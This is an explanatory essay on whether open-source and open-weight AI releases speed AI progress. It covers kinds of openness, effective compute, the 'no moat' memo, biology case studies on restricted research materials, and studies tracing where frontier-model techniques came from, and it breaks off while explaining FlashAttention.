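# Does open-source AI development speed up AI progress, and what would that mean for forecasts of transformative AI?

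## What do "open-source AI" and "faster progress" mean here?

Open-source AI development means sharing research papers, code, data or finished AI models with the public. Supporters and critics alike often assume that thousands of outsiders build on each published advance, so powerful AI arrives sooner than it would if companies kept their work secret. Sceptics reply that the supply of computing power sets the pace of progress, that open models mostly follow closed ones, or that companies invest less in discoveries they have to give away. If openness has a large effect on that pace, anyone forecasting when AI will transform the economy has to account for it.

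A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, which a developer produces by running a learning program over huge amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change its behaviour with further training, or *fine-tuning*. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights private and sells access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests and get answers back. Those customers can use the model but cannot copy it.

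### Five kinds of openness

In an early academic paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as a set of separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratory of the time could have been more open, for instance by putting webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms. Five dimensions are relevant to the pace of progress, and real cases show that a developer can be open in one without being open in the others.

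Published research is the oldest form of openness in AI. In 2020, OpenAI described the design and training procedure of its language model GPT-3 in a long paper but did not release the weights. Readers could learn a good deal about how to build such a model, but they still needed the chips and money to do it.

Open code and tools are a separate category because they can be released without a model. PyTorch, a free software library that began at Facebook, supplies the building blocks for training neural networks. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020, while becoming less open itself. The library's maintainers also support particular open models. For example, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for running and further training a model that Meta released the same day.

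An example of open data is AgiBotWorld2026, a collection of recordings from robots working in homes, hotels, shops and warehouses, which the Chinese robotics company AgiBot released in April 2026. Anyone who downloads it still has to train a model. It was downloaded more than 900,000 times in thirty days, according to *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

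With open weights, by contrast, the user gets the finished model but often little of what went into it. Amazon, for example, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its free licence lets anyone download it, modify it and sell products built with it, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, which many "open" releases leave out.

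"Open source" can also mean that a project accepts outside contributions, which is what many people picture when they hear the term. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, was built by a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Its licence forbids a list of uses, so it fails the usual test for open-source software, even though its development was far more open to outsiders than that of most company models. Companies that release weights generally train the model in-house. Outsiders can then fine-tune their own copies, but their changes are not merged into the original the way patches are merged into a shared code base. Anyone who uses Linux to estimate how many people would contribute to an open AI model has to account for this difference.

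An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. An *open-source model*, in the stricter sense, also comes with code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of "open source" for large models to GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteer group EleutherAI released with training code, data and weights. Few prominent models now meet the stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks for a data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none in the sixteen notable open releases it examined. Some releases are fuller, such as a national model that Mozilla says a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code.

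Users disagree about how much this matters. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found "purists", some of whom reserve the term "open source" for models that others can rebuild, and "pragmatists", who welcome any release they can use. Both camps have a point about speed, because weights are enough for applying a model, but someone who wants to build a better one learns more from the method and the data.

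### How AI became less open, and then partly open again

In the 2010s the large laboratories published freely. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. The laboratories allowed this partly to recruit ambitious researchers, who preferred employers that let them build a public reputation. OpenAI, which started in December 2015, included the word "open" in its name.

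OpenAI also made the first well-known retreat from openness. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, and instead sold access through an API. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it no longer disclosed the model's size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it.

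Open weights for strong models came back partly by accident. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link on a public forum, making the weights available to anyone. The r/LocalLLaMA forum started in the same weeks, and Lee and colleagues counted 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments there by the end of January 2025. Meta deliberately released its next generation, Llama 2, to the public.

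In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method, but not the training data. Özcan and colleagues judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's closed model at the time. R1's release made Chinese developers central to the debate.

Anews lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai among the Chinese companies whose open-weight models have gained ground in late 2026. American firms have responded with open-weight models of their own. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of a model line it had at first kept closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters. Amazon's Ergo followed in December. The open-weight models in Amazon's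 (2026) comparison table for Ergo also include Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Calling a particular release open is safer than calling a company open. Alibaba released the weights of its smaller Qwen3.8-27B in August, but its Qwen4-Max is closed, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) points out. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched in November are also closed.

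### Training compute, software progress and effective compute

To say that something speeds AI up, one needs a measure of progress. The usual starting point is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. More of it generally gives a more capable model. Developers can also do better with the same amount. *Software progress* means improvement in algorithms and data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains how the two combine:

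effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. Its researchers then find a better way to filter the training data and can get the same result with a third of the computation, an efficiency gain of 3. If the laboratory uses the full 10²⁵ operations again, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵, because the old method would have needed that many operations to do as well. If it also quadruples the number of operations, its effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶. This is twelve times the original amount, an increase of slightly more than one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten).

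Suppose the laboratory now publishes its filter. A rival with a budget of 10²⁴ operations can use it to raise its effective budget to 3 × 10²⁴. That is still below the leader's original run, so the world's most capable model is no more capable than before. Publication gives rivals the factor of 3 for free, but it can't give them the factor of 4, which consists of chips and electricity.

Publication moves the frontier only if the leader gets something useful back from the rival. Suppose the rival improves the filter by another 20 percent and publishes that too. The leader adopts it and reaches 1.44 × 10²⁶. Even then, the leader has gained time only if it would not have found the same improvement as soon on its own.

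GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, illustrate software progress. They took about the same compute to train, but Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. The pace of these gains is much less certain, though Epoch AI roughly estimates a several-fold improvement per year.

Epoch AI's essay suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, which developers share less often than ideas. It also suggests that the size of an efficiency gain can depend on how much computing power is used. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These were very small training runs by current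 standards, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. If it does, the same published technique is worth more to a laboratory with more computing power, and openness about methods would help the leading laboratories most.

### Transformative AI and AGI

*Transformative AI* means AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation Open Philanthropy popularized a definition of this kind in 2016. Common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based instead on what a system can do. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

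AGI and transformative AI can arrive at different times. Many definitions would count a system as AGI if it matched people at nearly every task, even if it wasn't yet transformative because it cost more than their wages or because regulators kept it out of most workplaces. A collection of narrower systems that automated much of scientific research could transform the economy while still failing at tasks any adult can do.

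The choice of definition changes what openness could affect. The date of the first AGI depends on the most capable system anywhere, so wider access to older models matters only if it helps someone build that system. Transformation also requires people to use AI, so cheap, adaptable models might bring it forward even if the frontier didn't advance. But many forecasters ask only when somebody could first train a system *capable* of such effects, which depends mostly on the frontier.

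### Three things that could go faster

"Openness speeds up AI" can mean that the frontier advances faster, that followers catch up with it faster, or that existing capabilities spread more widely. Public evidence is plentiful for wider spread, decent for faster catch-up and thin for faster frontier progress, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, citing an autumn 2026 survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. This figure shows that the models have spread widely and been adapted often, but not whether any derivative contained an idea that a leading laboratory needed.

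Even the spread of AI models is hard to measure with a single number. OpenRouter is a service that routes requests to many different models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, reports that Chinese laboratories' models handled 73 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter in a week around the start of December, and American models handled 19 percent. The same article cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models held 81 percent of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike most AI users, OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, and its published figures do not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

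The usual measure of catching up is the *open-model lag*, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Mozilla puts it at a little over four months. A short lag is compatible with fast or slow progress at the frontier. For example, if the leading closed model reaches a milestone in January 2028 and an open model follows in May, the lag is four months. If they instead reach it in January and February 2030, the lag falls to one month even though both reach it later.

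*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can speed up a follower without speeding up the leader. An early case was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to figures in Epoch AI's essay, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if the compute used to train BERT is left out, though BERT had to be trained first and DistilBERT did not exceed it.

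Bostrom made a similar distinction. He argued that opening up existing research would speed up the use of current techniques, but only slightly, because so much was already public. He found it harder to say whether openness also speeds up new research, because that depends on how companies change their investment in response. These outcomes may well affect each other. A close follower could push the leading company to move faster, or could reduce the profits that pay for its next model, and download counts aren't evidence of either effect.

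### Faster than what?

Whether openness speeds progress, and by how much, can depend on which less open world we compare with the actual one. For example, we could compare DeepSeek's release of R1 with several alternatives. DeepSeek could have published its paper but kept the weights private, in which case other laboratories could still have tried the method. It could have kept both private and sold access, so that competitors knew such a model was possible but had to work out how to build it. Or it could never have trained R1 at all. The last comparison gives the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from DeepSeek's research rather than its decision to share it.

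The effect of openness as a whole can be much larger than the sum of the effects of single releases, because open models can substitute for one another. If one company stops releasing weights while five others continue, its users can switch to another open model, so the loss may be small. They would not have that option if all six companies stopped at once.

Some secrets would also leak in a closed world. Bostrom noted that staff and interns carry ideas with them when they change employers. A realistic comparison has to allow for such leaks, which make the open and closed worlds less different.

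Bostrom also distinguished a single laboratory's choice to be open from a general rule, such as a law or a strong professional norm, that pushes every developer towards openness. When one laboratory chooses openness, the others keep most of their incentives to invest, and he thought the effect on progress was plausibly positive, especially for theoretical work. He assumed that the money the laboratory gave up would not otherwise have paid for research, and he mentioned economic models in which even one developer's generosity crowds out commercial work. A general rule reduces every developer's chance to profit from a discovery, but it also cuts duplicated effort and lets information move between companies, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger.

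## Why might openness speed up research, and has it done so in other fields?

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time without using it up. Economists call such goods *non-rival*, and Bostrom counted software and knowledge about algorithms among them. If one laboratory spends a year finding a better training method and publishes it, a second laboratory can adopt the method by reading the paper and rewriting some code.

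The argument that openness speeds up research assumes that copying a method takes little work, which is only partly true. Bostrom noted that it takes time and effort to copy and implement someone else's idea. The argument also assumes that the second laboratory didn't already have the method, and that it will do something useful with the year it saved.

### How sharing could lead to faster research

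Sharing can save laboratories from repeating each other's work. Suppose three companies are trying to fix the same fault in their training software. If the first to finish publishes its fix, the other two can move on to something else. The later it publishes, the less work they save, and they save none if they have already finished. Sharing also saves less if the repeated work is useful, since three teams that attack a problem separately may find three different solutions, one of them much better than the others.

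Openness also lets more people search for the next improvement in parallel. If each of *n* teams has an independent chance *p* of finding it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, ten teams have a chance of about 10 percent and a hundred teams about 63 percent. People who cite open source's thousands of contributors are roughly making this argument. The formula applies only if the teams try different things, because a hundred teams running the same experiment are hardly better than one. Each team must also have the means to test an idea properly.

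Bostrom described an extreme case in which development is perfectly closed and every developer has to make all the necessary discoveries in-house. Large groups would then have an advantage out of proportion to their size. If development were open and the winner only had to add one last insight to a shared stock of ideas, he thought a group's chances might grow only in proportion to its size, so a small team would have a realistic chance of winning. This reasoning works best if the last step requires a new idea rather than a larger computer.

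Shared tools can become standards. When most researchers use PyTorch, one group can quickly run another's code, and an improvement to the library reaches all of them. The gain depends on the quality of the standard. If a popular library or chip runs one type of model much faster than another, researchers may neglect the slower type even if it would have been better in the long run.

Finally, open models and code let more people learn how to do AI research. A student who has studied the inner workings of an open-weight model knows things that an API customer can't easily learn. This speeds up research only if laboratories are short of skilled people and practice on small models carries over to large ones. Even then, the benefit arrives years later.

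All of these steps can work as described without advancing the frontier if the leading developer gets nothing useful back, as in the earlier example of the published data filter.

### How large an effect did Bostrom expect?

Bostrom argued that one developer's openness would plausibly speed up progress, but that a general rule of openness might not. He did not expect marginal increases in openness to have "more than a modest influence on the speed of AI development".

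He reasoned from economic theory and did not attach a number to that judgement. By "marginal", he meant the effect of adding a little more openness to a field that was already largely open, so we can't infer much from his answer about a large change in the other direction, such as the secrecy around GPT-4. "Modest" was relative to the other effects he was considering, and he was more worried that openness would make the race between developers closer.

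### The "no moat" memo

In April 2023, a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company that made a much bolder claim. An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, and the newsletter SemiAnalysis published it in May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, confirmed that the memo was genuine but said they disagreed with it. A *moat*, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

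Sernau was writing about the weeks after Meta's LLaMA leaked on 3 March. By 12 March somebody had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. A day later Stanford released Alpaca, a version that could follow instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang showed how to do the same training within hours on one consumer graphics card. On 19 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, which they had trained for $300. In April, Berkeley tested its model Koala against ChatGPT, and more than half the time users either preferred Koala or had no preference.

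Much of this rested on a technique called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA leaves the original table *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is a correction to it:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

Ordinary fine-tuning of a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of one such update at about $100 for the most popular model sizes. People could also share the small correction separately from the model and stack several corrections.

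He drew several predictions from this. Small models that many people improved would overtake large ones, and he recommended paying more attention to models below 20 billion parameters. Training from scratch would become a poor choice because it discarded the improvements others had made. Customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Open alternatives would eventually surpass OpenAI unless it became more open. Meta would come out ahead because outsiders were improving its model for free.

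He was right that cheap adaptation would become common, as the huge number of Qwen derivatives shows. He was also right that open models would stay fairly close behind, if Mozilla's estimate of the lag is about correct. Since 2024, Google has released the weights of small models in its Gemma series, as he advised.

Sernau's prediction about size has held up poorly. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo both have far more than 20 billion parameters and are larger even than the 540-billion-parameter model he cited as an example of Google's wasteful approach. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many recent models use only part of their parameters for each word. Still, the strongest open-weight models came from companies that trained very large new models themselves, which he had advised against, and not from volunteers making small updates to LLaMA.

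Open models also have not eclipsed closed ones. People still pay Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for access to their closed flagship models. Meta's record is mixed. Sernau expected Meta to profit from free labour, but it kept the first Muse Spark models closed before releasing an open-weight version.

The memo's evidence was also weaker than it looked. The $100 and $300 budgets left out what Meta had spent on training LLaMA, just as DistilBERT's low cost left out the training of BERT. The Vicuna team trained its model on conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4 grade the results, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Koala's score counted every tie in Koala's favour. Outsiders had found a very cheap way to make a model pleasant to talk to once somebody else had paid for the underlying model. This is evidence that they could catch up faster, but it is little evidence about who will build the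 next frontier model.

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, is among those who think the memo has aged well. The foundation promotes open-source software, so he has an interest in the answer. In *We Have No Moat*, Zemlin (2025) pointed to DeepSeek's R1 and to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version of Deep Research a day later, and Zemlin concluded that the closed companies' head start had shrunk to 24 hours. By his own account, though, the open version was "not yet comparable", and it copied a product that OpenAI had shown first. Fast copying might push OpenAI to hurry with its next product, but Zemlin gave no evidence that it had.

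### Stable Diffusion

Image generation, Sernau's favourite precedent, is a better example of outsiders adding something new. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. It had roughly a billion parameters and ran on a gaming PC. OpenAI's competing DALL-E 2 was available only as a service.

Outsiders soon added new abilities to Stable Diffusion. ControlNet, which researchers at Stanford published in February 2023, let users control a picture's layout with a sketch, a depth map or the outline of a human pose. The method freezes the original model and trains a copy of part of it to follow the extra input. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this to DALL-E 2, because the method requires access to the model's weights. Hobbyists also used LoRA to teach Stable Diffusion particular characters, objects and drawing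 styles, and shared the results on new websites.

Microsoft researchers published LoRA in 2021 as a way to adapt large language models, and hobbyists later applied it to images. The best-known tool of the open-weight movement therefore came from a corporate laboratory that shared its research. The Stable Diffusion community deserves credit for finding new uses for LoRA and making it easy to apply.

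Open weights probably brought controllable image generation forward, but with ControlNet, too, nobody can say by how long. OpenAI's own staff had DALL-E's weights and could have built a similar feature. Open weights let anyone with the idea try it, and someone did within six months.

Sernau judged success by product integrations, marketplaces, user interfaces and cultural impact, most of which measure how far a technology has spread. He also wrote that OpenAI's image models were becoming irrelevant, which proved premature. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, demand was so high that the company had to limit its use.

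The Stable Diffusion example may not extend to language models, mainly because of their size. Ergo has about a thousand times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, so a hobbyist with a graphics card who could run hundreds of experiments on Stable Diffusion could not load Ergo.

### What happened when one company restricted gene data

None of these AI examples has a proper comparison group. Biology has some, because historical accidents have sometimes made one set of research materials open and left a similar set restricted. Economists have used these cases to compare what scientists did with each set.

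The sequencing of the human genome was one such accident. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, required its laboratories to post new gene sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, began its own sequencing in 1999 and published a draft genome in 2001. Celera set conditions on the use of its data for genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The conditions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, which it had done for all of them by 2003.

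In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2013), the economist Heidi Williams followed 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on the link between each Celera gene and some human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

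Part of that gap arose because the public project had deliberately gone after genes with known medical importance, which left Celera with less interesting ones. To isolate the effect of Celera's conditions, Williams controlled for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001 and compared the same gene before and after it became public. She also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003, after checking that earlier scientific interest did not predict which group a gene fell into. Overall, she estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

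Scientists were soon publishing at similar rates on the genes released in 2002 and those released in 2003, but knowledge about the later group did not catch up during the years she studied. Her data were consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction. The gap arose even though academics could use the data and everyone knew the restrictions would end soon.

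Celera may have sped up genetics as a whole, even if it slowed research on its own share of the genes. The public project had planned to finish sequencing the genome in 2005. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the project moved its target up to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. Williams did not try to estimate this effect. But Celera's genes were only 6 percent of the total, so if they were otherwise typical, a 20 to 30 percent reduction in work on them would have reduced all follow-on research by roughly 1 or 2 percent. Having the whole genome two years sooner could easily have outweighed that loss.

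Her estimate may also overstate how much research the field as a whole lost. A scientist who avoided a Celera gene may have studied a different gene instead, and the comparison would still count that as lost research on the Celera gene.

### Mice that academics could suddenly use

The second case concerns laboratory mice genetically engineered to study diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two of the methods for making them, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required researchers to report to DuPont every year, limited how they could share mice with colleagues, and gave the company a share of the revenue from any later product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academics. Knock-out mice, made with a third method, had been openly available all along.

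In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used the knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations as the comparison group. Scientists who create a new mouse publish an article about it, which later users of the mouse normally cite. The economists therefore tracked the use of 2,171 kinds of mice by counting citations to these articles before and after the agreements. They concluded that easier access brought in new researchers, led to more varied research, and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

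The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*. Once the agreements had had time to affect publications, citations to the newly opened mice were 30 percent higher than the comparison group would have predicted. The effect grew over time, from 22 percent in the first three years to 43 percent later. Most of it came from newcomers:

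| Citations to the newly opened mice (2009 draft) | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |

The new work also covered new topics. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) summarises one test of this. Articles about a given mouse usually introduce fewer new topics each year, because researchers keep covering similar ground. That decline continued for the knock-out mice, but new topics increased again for the Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements.

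This is the biological case most similar to releasing model weights. Scientists could already read how to make a Cre-lox mouse, much as anyone could read the GPT-3 paper, but they didn't have the mouse, and making one took at least 18 months. Access to the finished mouse made a large difference even though the method was public.

The study has limits. Only 130 of the 2,171 mice were made with DuPont's methods, and only 28 of those were Cre-lox mice. Nearly all the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, so the results describe publicly funded scientists, who did not depend on selling what they found. DuPont had also invented its methods before it gave up its terms, so the economists could not test whether a company would have paid for that work if it had expected to lose control of it.

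### Cell collections and a programming contest

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2011) studied *biological resource centres*, which store microbes, cell lines and other living materials, check that they are what their labels claim, and send them to any qualified laboratory. These centres tend to collect important materials, so a simple comparison would overstate their effect. Furman and Stern therefore looked at collections that had moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. They compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers, and found that the move increased follow-on research. The mouse study used the same basic method.

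However, a resource centre provides access and also guarantees that the cells aren't contaminated or mislabelled, which was a common problem when scientists passed samples to one another. The effect therefore combines access with quality control. In AI, a resource centre is more like a well-tested and documented release than a set of files on a server.

These three studies compare more access with less. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) instead asked when people should share, and could test this with an experiment. They ran a prize contest in which several hundred programmers worked on a difficult problem in computational biology. Some competed under *intermediate disclosure*, which let them see and reuse one another's code during the contest. Others worked in secret, and their solutions were disclosed only at the end.

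When people could see each other's solutions along the way, fewer took part actively, and active participants put in less effort. But their results were better on average, because they could start from the best code submitted so far. Groups that kept their solutions secret tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more.

Early sharing narrowed the search because it pulled people towards whatever was already winning. Suppose one approach scores 70 today and can never get beyond 80, while another scores 60 but could eventually reach 95. Contestants who see both will sensibly improve the first, and may not discover the second's potential for a long time. When work is kept secret, a few people stick with the second approach because they don't know they are behind. If the early leader is the best approach, though, sharing saves everyone a lot of time.

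This seems to contradict the mouse study, in which openness made research more varied. The results probably differ because the two groups had different goals. The geneticists applied a finished tool to their own questions, so more users meant more questions. The programmers were all competing for the best score on the same problem. AI has both kinds of work. A hospital and a robotics company that adapt the same open-weight model are like the geneticists, while laboratories competing on the same benchmarks are more like the programmers. If so, openness could make the uses of AI more varied while making frontier developers' methods more alike. In the parallel search formula, the number of independent attempts would then be smaller than the number of teams.

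### Why biology may be a poor guide to AI

The biology studies measure papers, citations and diagnostic tests, not the speed of research. A 30 percent rise in citations to a set of mice doesn't mean that science reached some goal 30 percent sooner, and some of the extra papers may have been minor. Much of the additional work also applied an existing tool to new questions, which in AI corresponds more to spreading existing capabilities than to advancing the frontier.

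The restrictions also shut out different people. DuPont's terms hindered most of the academics who wanted to use its mice. Frontier AI developers already have their own weights and unpublished methods, so they lack only what their rivals keep secret, and they lack it for less time if staff change jobs and competitors catch up within months.

The cost of computing is probably the biggest difference. After the agreements, an academic laboratory that could not afford 18 months of breeding could order a DuPont mouse for a small fee and do the experiment with its usual staff and equipment, so openness had removed the most expensive obstacle. A published AI method is free, but finding out whether it improves a frontier model may take a training run that only a handful of companies can afford. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between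 developers are in computation and data.

Suppose the leading laboratories have 5,000 promising ideas and enough computing power to test 1,000 of them properly each year. If openness brings in 30 percent more ideas, the list grows to 6,500, but the laboratories can still test only 1,000 a year. They gain if some of the new ideas are better than those they would otherwise have tested, and if they can tell which ones. They gain much more if outsiders can sort the good ideas from the bad with small experiments whose results hold up at full scale.

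## Which techniques in leading models came from open work?

Outside ideas speed up a leading laboratory only if some of them end up in its models. A direct way to check is to list the techniques in a strong model and find out who published each one first. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in unusual detail.

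### A catalogue of 36 techniques

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, wanted to know whether restricting computing power would slow research. He read the reports on the two models and on three earlier models in the same families, and picked out 36 techniques that the developers had used or adapted with a citation. For each technique, he added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He covered only *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

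His appendix also gives the sector in which each technique originated. A count of its rows gives 7 academic and 29 industrial origins:

| Type of technique | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 1 | 7 |
| Preparing data and splitting text into units | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper computation | 2 | 5 |
| Rules for dividing compute between model size and data | 0 | 2 |
| Spreading training over many chips | 1 | 8 |
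| Training procedure | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **29** |

The two labels are coarse. Tim Dettmers was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when he led the work on running models with 8-bit numbers, which is labeled "industrial." Barnett had no label for volunteers, but none of the 36 papers seems to be volunteer work. These techniques became public mostly because well-funded companies let their paid researchers publish, so Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't show what thousands of unpaid contributors can do.

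At least eight of the techniques, including the Transformer, came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, whose flagship models are now closed. Barnett was therefore often tracing knowledge from today's closed developers to open-weight ones. A list of what Meta and DeepSeek used can't show how much useful knowledge flows back to closed developers.

The newest entries come from fewer organisations. DeepSeek produced five of the eight dated 2024, and Meta produced two. Barnett warned that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, so the pattern partly reflects whose models he chose.

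Many of the techniques took little compute to develop. About half would have needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half would have needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, which fit in one server. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations. Most of those nine were ways to do the same calculation more efficiently, which researchers could check with short runs, although some needed hundreds of chips at once.

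Among the other 27 techniques, the compute used per technique grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the total compute used was higher. But the researchers had little reason to save compute, and Barnett thought they could probably have managed with less.

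### Techniques that nobody published

Barnett could only include techniques that developers had written down, so every technique in the catalogue is public. The share of Llama 3's known ingredients that came from published research is therefore 100 percent almost by definition. Any better techniques that OpenAI discovered and kept secret would be missing. Meta and DeepSeek also didn't release their training data, so the catalogue probably undercounts the data improvements that Epoch AI suspects are very important.

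An earlier study had the same problem. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, started from a survey of language models and traced each technique to the earliest paper that introduced it. They then went through the reports on the ten largest publicly documented language models and recorded which techniques each model used. This counts a widely used technique more heavily than one that a single developer tried:

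| Company | Techniques originated | Times adopted in the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because their developers had disclosed too little. They also excluded techniques that came only from academia, such as the popular Adam training method, so their results don't show how much universities contributed. They called some of their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that dropping one debatable technique would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. The study is now most useful for its method and as a record of the years when Google still published most of its important work.

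OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is an example of what such studies miss. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024 without explaining how to train such a model. When DeepSeek published its method for R1 four months later, Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. A catalogue of published techniques would list those ideas as DeepSeek's, although OpenAI had them first.

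OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offer some evidence of what a closed laboratory takes from outsiders. Their documentation names several public techniques, including two whose histories follow. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI may have used only public methods in gpt-oss to avoid revealing its own.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is the best example of a university contribution. *Attention* is the step in which a Transformer compares each *token*, a word or piece of a word, with the others in the text. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this produces a table of about 67 million scores, and a model computes many such tables. Ordinary code wrote each table to the chip's main memory and then read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic.

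In 2022 Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and four co-authors found a way to avoid storing the table. Their program works through it in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. The difficulty is that attention turns scores into proportions, which requires a total over a whole row. The program keeps a running total instead. If the largest score so far is *m* and a new block raises it to *m′*, the update is:

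new total = old total × e^(*m* − *m′*) + sum of e^(*score* − *m′*) over the new block

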